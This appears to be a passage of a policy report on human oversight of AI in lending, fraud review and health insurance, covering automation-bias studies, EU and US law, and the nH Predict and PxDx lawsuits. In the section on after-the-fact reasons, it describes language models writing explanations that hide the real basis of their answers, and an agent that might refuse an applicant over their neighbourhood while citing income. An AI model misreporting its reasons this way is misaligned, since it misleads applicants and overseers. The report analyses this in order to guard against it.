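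The maker of a product built on another company's language model has less control, because the supplier may change the model on its own schedule and for reasons unrelated to medicine. The maker cannot describe such an update in advance, but it can describe how it will respond, for example by staying on the old version until the new one has passed every test. To do this, it needs a contract that lets it keep the old version (*version pinning*) and requires the supplier to announce changes. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate both terms now. Pinning only delays the switch, because suppliers eventually retire old models.

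The FDA is considering a range of rules for changes to generative AI-enabled medical devices, from a note in the maker's quality records to approval before the change takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency also asks how makers should detect changes to a supplier's model, and suggests a voluntary file in which the supplier could give it confidential information about the model, including commitments to announce updates. The FDA recognises that suppliers have little incentive to disclose this information.

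Bank supervisors do not authorise models one by one, so they have no equivalent of an approved plan. A bank could still write its own plan for the agent in case A, stating which updates trigger a full retest, how many stored alerts the new version must handle correctly, and who can return the agent to the old version. Until the new version passes, the bank could lower the agent's payment limit or require an analyst to approve each release.

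## Whether human review catches errors

A bank that doesn't fully trust an agent can have an analyst approve each of its actions, as Utah has physicians do in the first phase of its prescription pilot. The OCC suggests more direct human oversight for the most consequential uses. These safeguards depend on reviewers noticing errors. In experiments, reviewers often miss them, although some ways of organizing the review work much better than others.

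### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the agent in case A proposes to release the $9,000 transfer and an analyst has to approve it. To catch a mistake, the analyst needs:

- *Evidence.* The agent's summary will leave out whatever the agent overlooked, so the analyst must also see the payment history and device records.
- *Time.* Three minutes may be enough to read a summary, but not to call the customer. Critics make the same complaint about insurers' physicians who sign off denials of coverage in bulk.
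- *Competence.* The analyst must know how scams work and where the agent tends to go wrong.
- *Authority.* Clicking "reject" must stop the payment without a manager's consent.
- *Freedom from penalty.* An analyst with a target of 160 cases a day falls behind by investigating one properly.

If one condition for effective review is missing, the others can be useless. An expert with full authority but only three minutes per case will mostly approve the system's decisions. People also defer more to a machine when its output is harder to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

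### Physicians given wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product, in an experiment published as *Automation Bias in Mammography*. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

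| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made up the suggestions, and 30% of the later ones were wrong, probably far more than a hospital would tolerate in a real product. But radiologists would also have more reason to trust a more accurate product. Experience gave better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers. When the AI marked aneurysms that weren't there, inexperienced readers rated only 7 of 30 readings as normal, down from 19 without AI. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as normal with or without AI.

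Reviewers trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians in the trial had all taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They were given six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. The half who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning. The other half, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases, scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

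If the errors affected only the three flawed cases, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Roughly 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group working without AI, so it measures the harm from bad advice but can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone.

An obvious way to help reviewers catch errors in AI advice is to show them its sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 46 physicians in dermatology. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an AI's answer with its citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

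Physicians who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so the questions where a citation seemed to support the AI may have been harder. Still, an agent that backs a bad release with a convincing list of account records could mislead a fraud analyst in the same way.

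Warnings about individual cases look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light rating that the researchers derived from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without warnings. The researchers tested both signals together, so it is unclear which one helped.

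### Reviewers in lending, debt collection and fraud

No published trial seems to have tested fraud analysts or compliance staff reviewing deliberately faulty AI advice. The closest is an experiment on lending and hiring by the European Commission's research centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany make decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether the AI was fair or discriminatory.

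These overseers departed from the advice almost half the time, but they were no more likely to do so when the AI discriminated. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the European Commission concludes that such staff need guidance on overriding recommendations. Without that guidance, staff who have the authority to overrule the AI may not know when their employer wants them to use it.

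*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found a weaker effect in debt cases. If a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can give the collector a *default judgment*, but someone should still check the collector's paperwork. Reviewers using AI tended to rely too much on its wrong recommendations, though their results differed only slightly from those of reviewers without AI. The effect may be weaker because checking whether a file contains a sworn declaration is easier than interpreting a mammogram.

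### Losing the skill to check

Staff who mostly review a machine's work get less practice at doing that work themselves. Budzyń and colleagues, whose study is summarized in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), examined whether endoscopists became worse at finding growths without AI at four Polish centres that introduced it in late 2021. They compared only colonoscopies performed without AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share in which the endoscopist found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

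Zhou cautions that the study was observational, that the patients differed between the two periods, and that the researchers did not report how long endoscopists spent looking. But at least one difference between the patients should have raised the detection rate rather than lowered it. The share of women fell from 62% to 55%, and endoscopists find adenomas more often in men.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill among endoscopists in Norway after they stopped using AI. The study followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Inexperienced endoscopists found more while using AI, but there was no clear gain afterwards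 once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

The margin of error in the Norwegian result allows for a fall to about 23% among experienced endoscopists, almost as large as the one found in Poland. Loss of skill is therefore plausible but unproven. It would harm a bank most after a faulty agent was switched off, because analysts who had spent a year approving the agent's proposals would have to investigate every alert themselves.

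### A thousand actions a day

If the agent in case A proposes 1,000 actions a day and each review takes three minutes, the bank needs 50 hours of review a day, or seven analysts. If the analysts catch a fraction *c* of the agent's errors, a fraction 1 − *c* remains. The table uses invented values of *c* that fall as errors become rarer.

| Agent's error rate | Errors a day | *c* | Errors left a day | Review hours per error caught |
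|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 0.8 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 0.6 | 2 | 17 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 167 |

There are good reasons to expect *c* to fall. An analyst who sees one error in 1,000 cases gets little practice at recognising errors and learns that approving is nearly always right. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* raises the related concern that a higher share of cancers in a radiologist's reading list may unconsciously shift the radiologist's threshold for flagging an image. A list with very few errors could shift an analyst's threshold the other way.

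Planners often have to guess *c*. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in the US food assistance programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they examine. In the bottom row's case, a bank that assumed 80% would expect about six errors to get through in a 30-day month, but 21 would.

Analysts also overrule correct actions. If they do this in 1% of cases, they add about ten mistakes a day. That may be worthwhile in the top row, where they catch 16 errors a day, but in the bottom row they catch only one about every three days. The harm from each mistake matters as well as the number of mistakes, because delaying an honest payment for an hour does less harm than sending $9,000 to a thief.

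### The argument that oversight gives false security

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies demand. He argues that requiring it anyway gives agencies a false sense of security about adopting algorithms and makes vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm the algorithms cause.

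The argument also applies to case A. A bank's risk committee might refuse to let an unreliable agent release payments alone, but agree if an analyst must approve each one. If the analyst catches 30% of the errors, customers still suffer most of the harm that worried the committee. When a customer complains, the vendor and the manager who bought the agent can both point to the analyst who clicked "approve". Green would instead require institutions to justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that any human oversight they propose works.

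The later experiments support much of this, but "cannot" is too strong. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians whose own answer was right kept it in about 65% of cases when they were given wrong advice. A reviewer who stops 65% of errors is valuable as long as the bank plans for the errors that get through.

The bank can estimate *c* by planting known errors in the queue. If analysts catch 24 of 30, *c* is probably between about 61% and 92%. The estimate may still be too high, because planting errors makes errors more common and analysts may learn to recognise the planted ones.

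### Getting more from reviewers

Selective review focuses people's time on doubtful cases, and card companies already use it. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes a system that approves transactions with very low risk scores, declines those with very high ones and sends the rest to analysts, who can approve, decline or escalate them.

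Suppose the bank in case A sends its analysts only the 100 most doubtful of the 1,000 actions, and these contain 12 of the day's 20 errors. Errors now make up 12% of the queue instead of 2%. Spending 15 minutes on each action would take the analysts only 25 hours in total. No one sees any of the other eight errors unless the bank also reviews a random sample of the remaining 900 actions.

Whether selective review saves money depends partly on how much fraud the reviewers catch. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) gives a formula that compares the review costs saved with the fraud that reviewers would have stopped, with further terms for automatic blocks. If a bank's reviews take three minutes each, dropping 900 of them would save 45 hours, or $2,250 at $50 an hour. Suppose those 900 actions would release $4,000 to thieves if nobody reviewed them. Reviewers who catch 80%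 of fraud by value would have stopped $3,200 of that, so dropping the reviews would lose money. If they catch only 40%, they would have stopped $1,600, and the bank would save money by dropping the reviews. The formula gives less guidance on harm to customers, which the bank may not count.

In a *second-reader* design, the person and the machine judge the case separately. Some breast cancer screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, and AI can replace one of them. In case A, an analyst would study the transfer without seeing the agent's conclusion, and the bank would release the money only if both approved it. This prevents the agent's answer from influencing the analyst, but both could still believe the same lie in a message from the thief.

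The bank should also send cases where the analyst and the agent disagree to a different reviewer. Chanda and colleagues had physicians record their own answers first, and some still abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's. An analyst who can revise a decision after seeing the agent's may do the same.

People and AI together sometimes do better than either alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial, students with a language model diagnosed more accurately than both students without one and the model alone. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of an AI's responses. Cardiologists who oversaw the AI usually spotted them, and the combination produced fewer errors overall. The cardiologists reported the fabrications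 themselves, so the 6.5% may exclude any they missed.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three less encouraging trials in which physicians worked with AI. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnosis. In the other two, AI improved physicians' results, but physicians with AI did not reliably beat the AI alone. These trials measured average performance, which can hide rare disasters, and a bank or hospital may want a reviewer mainly to stop those.

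### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness and systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They also include systems that only advise a human, and the European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a score that supports a mortgage decision. A loan officer who lends despite a low score would therefore still be using a high-risk system.

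The oversight requirement probably wouldn't apply to the agent in case A, because the agent doesn't assess creditworthiness and the Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud. DLA Piper (2026) notes that this exemption does not cover checks for money laundering, but that systems for such checks are often outside the high-risk category anyway. Health insurance has a similar gap, since the Commission treats a system that prices a policy as high-risk, but not one that decides whether a claim is valid. Systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care are high-risk.

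For medical products, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives two conditions. The AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must need assessment by an outside body. The renewal system in case B would probably meet both if its maker sold it in the EU.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's official text, requires that the people assigned to oversee a system be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names. Only certain biometric identification systems require two people to confirm a result separately before anyone acts on it, and this rule has exceptions for police and border control.

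These provisions cover evidence and authority reasonably well. Article 26 also requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or protects an analyst who misses a target because they stopped payments. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act, by focusing on the companies that provide AI, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness of the bias is also a weak remedy, since flawed advice lowered physicians' scores in Qazi's trial even though their training had covered critical evaluation of AI output.

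An article in The Parliament Magazine proposes that the Act require tests of human oversight. In an experiment its authors ran, people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked. A testing requirement would answer much of Green's objection, because before relying on reviewers, a company would have to show how many errors they catch.

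Banks and hospitals do not yet have to meet the European Union's high-risk AI requirements. According to Cooley, amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the deadline for credit and insurance systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators cite late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight in the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The law also requires employers only to support their staff's understanding of AI, no longer to ensure it.

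Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that credit and insurance systems already on the market before December 2027 are generally covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A bank could therefore run an unchanged credit-scoring formula for years without being covered, but it would have more trouble arguing that a lending agent is exempt if the supplier keeps replacing its language model.

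## What a person refused credit or medical coverage is owed

The EU AI Act's oversight rules concern how an organization supervises its system. A person whom the system has refused needs to know what they can demand for themselves. They might be entitled to:

- *A reason*, meaning an explanation of why the decision went against them.
- *An appeal*, meaning a fresh look at the case by someone who can reverse the result.
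- *A human decision*, meaning that a person judges the case, either at the start or on request.

An institution can provide an explanation, human review or a chance to appeal without providing the other two. A bank that refuses everyone with a credit score below 660 can tell an applicant who scored 648 exactly which debts lowered the score, even if nobody reviewed the file and nobody will reconsider the decision. An insurer can have a physician sign every refusal and still send letters that don't give the reasons.

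| Situation | Reason | Appeal | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lender refuses a loan | Yes | No general right | No |
| EU lender refuses a loan automatically | Yes, on request | Yes, the applicant can contest it | Yes, on request |
| Medicare Advantage insurer refuses care as unnecessary | Yes | Yes, at several levels | Yes |
| US bank freezes an account | No general right | No general right | No |

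### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the federal law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B is the CFPB's rule for applying it. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses credit or takes another adverse action, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

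Suppose the bank writes to the applicant who scored 648, "You did not achieve a qualifying score under our credit standards." Regulation B expressly treats this as insufficient, because it only restates the refusal. A sufficient notice might read, "Your card balances are too high relative to your credit limits, and you made two payments more than 60 days late in the past year." The applicant can check both facts and correct them if they are wrong. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant to the score, a free copy of the report and a way to dispute errors in it.

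The lender doesn't have to explain how much each factor counted, say what would have changed the outcome, or offer an appeal. But under Regulation B, a lender that considers credit history must also consider, if the applicant asks, information suggesting that the history is misleading. An applicant who missed payments because of a long illness could use this rule. It comes close to a right to be heard, though it doesn't require the lender to have a person read the explanation.

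### What the CFPB withdrew

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to algorithms. Circular 2022-03 rejected the excuse that a lender's technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand", as quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on the regulator's sample form when it was not the real reason. For instance, if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shopped, giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too vague.

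CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores in hiring. The bureau left at least 33 other guidance documents in place, including a circular on credit card rewards, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Revokes Guidance in Sweeping Rollback of Agency Policies and Priorities* (2025).

The withdrawal did not change lenders' duties to applicants. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the bureau withdrew 67 documents without disputing any of their content. The statute and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific reasons, and the official commentary on Regulation B still requires those reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered. But lenders have lost a clear statement of how the regulator applies these requirements to complex models, and applicants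 have less reason to expect the regulator to enforce them.

A rule that the CFPB published in April 2026 changed Regulation B but kept the duty to give reasons. Since 21 July, the regulation has no longer recognised *disparate impact*, the theory that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). That standard had been in Regulation B since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

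In automated lending, an individual refusal notice cannot reveal a pattern across applicants. A lender might truthfully tell each of 1,000 refused applicants that they had not lived at their address for long enough. None of them could tell from their own letter that the model refused Black applicants twice as often as white applicants with the same repayment prospects. Greenberg Traurig thinks courts may not accept the CFPB's interpretation of ECOA, and KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) notes that the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact have not changed. A mortgage lender therefore still has reason to test its model for such patterns.

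### Reasons worked out afterwards

Even a simple scorecard doesn't settle which reasons belong in the notice. The lender has to compare the applicant with somebody, and Regulation B's commentary accepts at least two comparisons: with applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off, and with all applicants. These can put different reasons first, as in this invented example:

| Factor | This applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Average for all applicants |
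|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 40 | 60 | 65 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 45 | 75 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant lost 20 points on balances and 15 on history. Compared with all applicants, they lost 25 on balances and 45 on history. Both comparisons are accurate. The choice between them does little harm here because the notice has room for both factors, but a model with hundreds of inputs may have many factors that narrowly miss the list.

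A machine-learning model usually scores inputs in combination instead of adding up separate points for each. The effect of a high card balance may depend on the applicant's income, how long they have been borrowing and a dozen other things. Lenders therefore use a second program to estimate each input's contribution. It changes one or more inputs, reruns the model and records how the score changes. Some of these changes create applicants who couldn't exist, such as a 22-year-old with 25 years of credit history, and the model's scores for them still affect the estimate. Two such programs can rank the inputs differently for the same refusal.

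A lender can partly check the reasons given in a denial notice by changing every factor named there to an acceptable value and running the model again. If the applicant's score still falls far short of approval, the notice probably omits something important. The check takes little effort, but Regulation B does not require it.

Language-model agents make the problem worse because they can write a fluent reason for any outcome. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. Current models are much stronger, but a lender still can't assume that an agent's written explanation is complete. An agent might refuse an applicant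 because of their neighbourhood but write that their income was too low. The notice would then give a false reason, even though it was as specific as the law requires.

A bank avoids most of this if it uses the agent only to collect documents and makes the decision with a scorecard whose points it can read directly.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

EU law does more to ensure that a person makes the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

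The right has three exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The exceptions are much narrower for decisions that use health data.

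Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a lender cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions just by having an employee click "confirm". The employee must have the authority and competence to change the result. A harder problem arises when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. A German woman who had been refused a loan had asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, how it calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details as a trade secret. It argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court reasoned that the applicant might otherwise get no explanation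 from either company, because the agency would have made no decision and the lender couldn't explain the score.

At the bank with the fixed cut-off of 660, the score is clearly the decision. The loan officer who reads the whole file and lends at 648 does not draw strongly on it. An officer who approves everyone above 660 and refuses everyone below falls between these two cases. Article 22 probably still covers the score there, because the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. But the ruling doesn't set a percentage of decisions that must follow the score, so a lender whose officers depart from it in one case out of ten can't be sure whether Article 22 applies.

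Under the ruling, an applicant may have to contest the score with the credit agency and then ask the lender to reconsider, because an employee of the agency can correct a wrong debt in the file but can't grant the loan.

### How much explanation the EU requires

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk.

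The court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. The applicant who scored 648 could be told, "With card balances below 30% of your limits, you would have scored 665." This is more useful than a US notice, which names the factor but need not show how much it matters.

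A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law can't automatically exclude trade secrets from disclosure. The ruling deals less well with explanations worked out after the decision, because a statement about which changes would alter the score can be true without describing how the model reached that score.

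The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on automated decisions by replacing the general restriction in Article 22 of the UK GDPR, with effect from February 2026. A lender may now make significant decisions by automation alone on most of the usual legal grounds for using data, provided it tells the applicant about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tight limits remain for health data and other sensitive information, so an insurer using diagnoses has much less freedom to automate decisions than a lender using bank statements.

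UK and EU rules differ less for lending than they appear to. EU lenders could already rely on the contract exception, and applicants in both places get a human decision mainly by asking for one after a refusal. In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed letting companies use that exception even when a person could have made the decision.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care, until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026). Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the health insurance industry's practices.

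Lokken's estate and other patients with Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under Medicare's rules, sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth has a program called nH Predict that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with similar past patients. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of physicians' judgement and threatened to fire employees who departed from the estimates. Potter reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days.

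UnitedHealth denies this, saying that medical directors make the decisions (Minnesota Star Tribune, *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025). If the 1% target governed decisions, as the patients allege, a European court could easily find that the insurer drew strongly on the prediction.

The 90% error rate that made the case famous is also an allegation. The patients claim that over 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but according to Potter they also say that about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and about 180 reversals. Nobody re-examined the other 99,800, and the 90% rate may not apply to them because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The true share of wrong denials could therefore be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

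Broader figures for Medicare Advantage are firmer evidence of the same problem. Potter reports that in 2023 insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval, patients appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Roughly 300,000 refusals were therefore reversed, and 2.8 million were never challenged. If only a quarter of the unchallenged refusals were wrong, that would be 700,000 wrongly refused requests in one year.

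No court has yet decided what nH Predict did. In February 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) decided only whether the case could continue. Patients normally have to finish Medicare's four levels of appeal before suing, and none of these patients had. The judge excused them because they alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that got close to the end of the process. He had to treat these allegations as true at that stage. If they are true, patients could appeal but could never get a final decision.

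The judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The two surviving claims rest on UnitedHealth's insurance documents, in which the company told members that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about their care. The patients' claim to a human decision therefore depends on what the company promised them, and an insurer could weaken it by changing the wording of its documents.

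In March 2026 a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to disclose documents on how nH Predict works, whether UnitedHealth designed it to replace physicians, what savings the company expected and what its internal AI Review Board concluded. Under the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), UnitedHealth may withhold the program's source code, data, rules and medical guidelines. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That timing fits the patients' account, but it doesn't show which denials were wrong or that the program caused them. The judge expressly left open whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to decide coverage.

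The parties are still gathering evidence. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026), the patients argue that members overpaid for plans that lacked the promised human review. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence to this argument, the *filed-rate doctrine*, which can bar lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may have moved, since Georgetown Law's litigation tracker lists another scheduling order on 18 September.

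### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna used a list called PxDx, which matched tests and treatments with the diagnoses for which it would pay. When a claim didn't match, a computer flagged it and a Cigna doctor signed the denial, often in a batch. According to internal documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months.

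A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected cases without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said the system never stopped anyone from getting care, because the reviews came after treatment, but patients could still be left with the bill.

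One of them was a physician in Maryland whose own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to cover the test, writing that it was not "medically necessary". On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. Cigna had given him a doctor's signature, a stated reason and an appeal, but it took an independent reviewer to reverse the denial, seven months after the test.

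Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal. If an insurer refuses 1,000 claims of $350 each, and 5% of patients appeal and all of them win, it pays out $17,500 and keeps $332,500, less the cost of handling the appeals. It therefore has little financial reason to find out which refusals were wrong. Many of them may be correct, and the former executive who developed PxDx told ProPublica that it targeted care Cigna considered unnecessary or harmful.

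The reporting led to a lawsuit in California. In its answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx appears to be closer to a lookup table than to AI, but the effect on patients was the same. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims but let others proceed because Cigna itself required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026). As in the UnitedHealth case, no court has ruled on whether the company did what the patients allege.

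### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Medicare Advantage members have had stronger protections on paper since 2024. An insurer must follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria where they exist and must consider the individual patient's circumstances. A physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review the case before the insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. In February 2024 CMS, the Medicare agency, told insurers that they cannot end a patient's care based solely on a program's prediction of how long the patient will need it. Since January 2026, insurers have also had to give a specific reason, for most services, when they refuse advance approval.

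These rules cover all three entitlements, but patients mostly depend on CMS for enforcement. In November 2024, CMS proposed further safeguards for insurers' use of AI, but it left them out of the final rule in April 2025.

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI, algorithms and other software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may do that, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history. Insurers may still use software in the review, but the software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. The law also applies to reviews after treatment, and it covers any "software tool", so an insurer cannot avoid it by arguing that its list is not an algorithm.

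A doctor cannot consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so reviews like those ProPublica described would break this law. But the law sets no minimum time, and a doctor who spends 90 seconds agreeing with the software would be much harder to challenge. That is a realistic worry because reviewers tend to defer to a machine's suggestion.

Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed similar laws in 2025, but the laws differ in how much a refusal may depend on AI. Nebraska forbids an insurer to use AI as the sole basis for a refusal, so a refusal that rests partly on AI is lawful. Texas bars automated systems from making a refusal even in part. A brief human check could therefore satisfy Nebraska's law, but an insurer in Texas would have to show that a human reviewer reached the conclusion independently.

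State laws also leave out many patients. Federal law generally stops states from regulating employers' self-funded health plans, which cover most Americans insured through work. It also overrides nearly all state rules for Medicare Advantage, as the Minnesota judge's ruling illustrates. SB 1120 would not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California instead of Wisconsin.

### Medicare's own trial

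Traditional Medicare has rarely required advance approval for treatment. In January 2026 CMS began testing it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), is due to run until the end of 2031. It covers a limited set of services that CMS considers prone to overuse, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees.

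A technology company in each state reviews requests with the help of AI. If the software finds that a request meets Medicare's criteria, the company can approve it quickly, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. This makes sense for patients, because a wrong refusal can leave them without treatment, while a wrong approval mostly costs Medicare money.

The companies in the trial receive a share of the money that Medicare saves through their refusals, adjusted for the quality of their work. Refusing a necessary operation reduces spending just as refusing an unnecessary one does, so this arrangement can reward wrong refusals. Lower spending alone would therefore be a poor measure of the trial's success. CMS also needs to know how many refusals turn out to be wrong and what happens to patients who give up.

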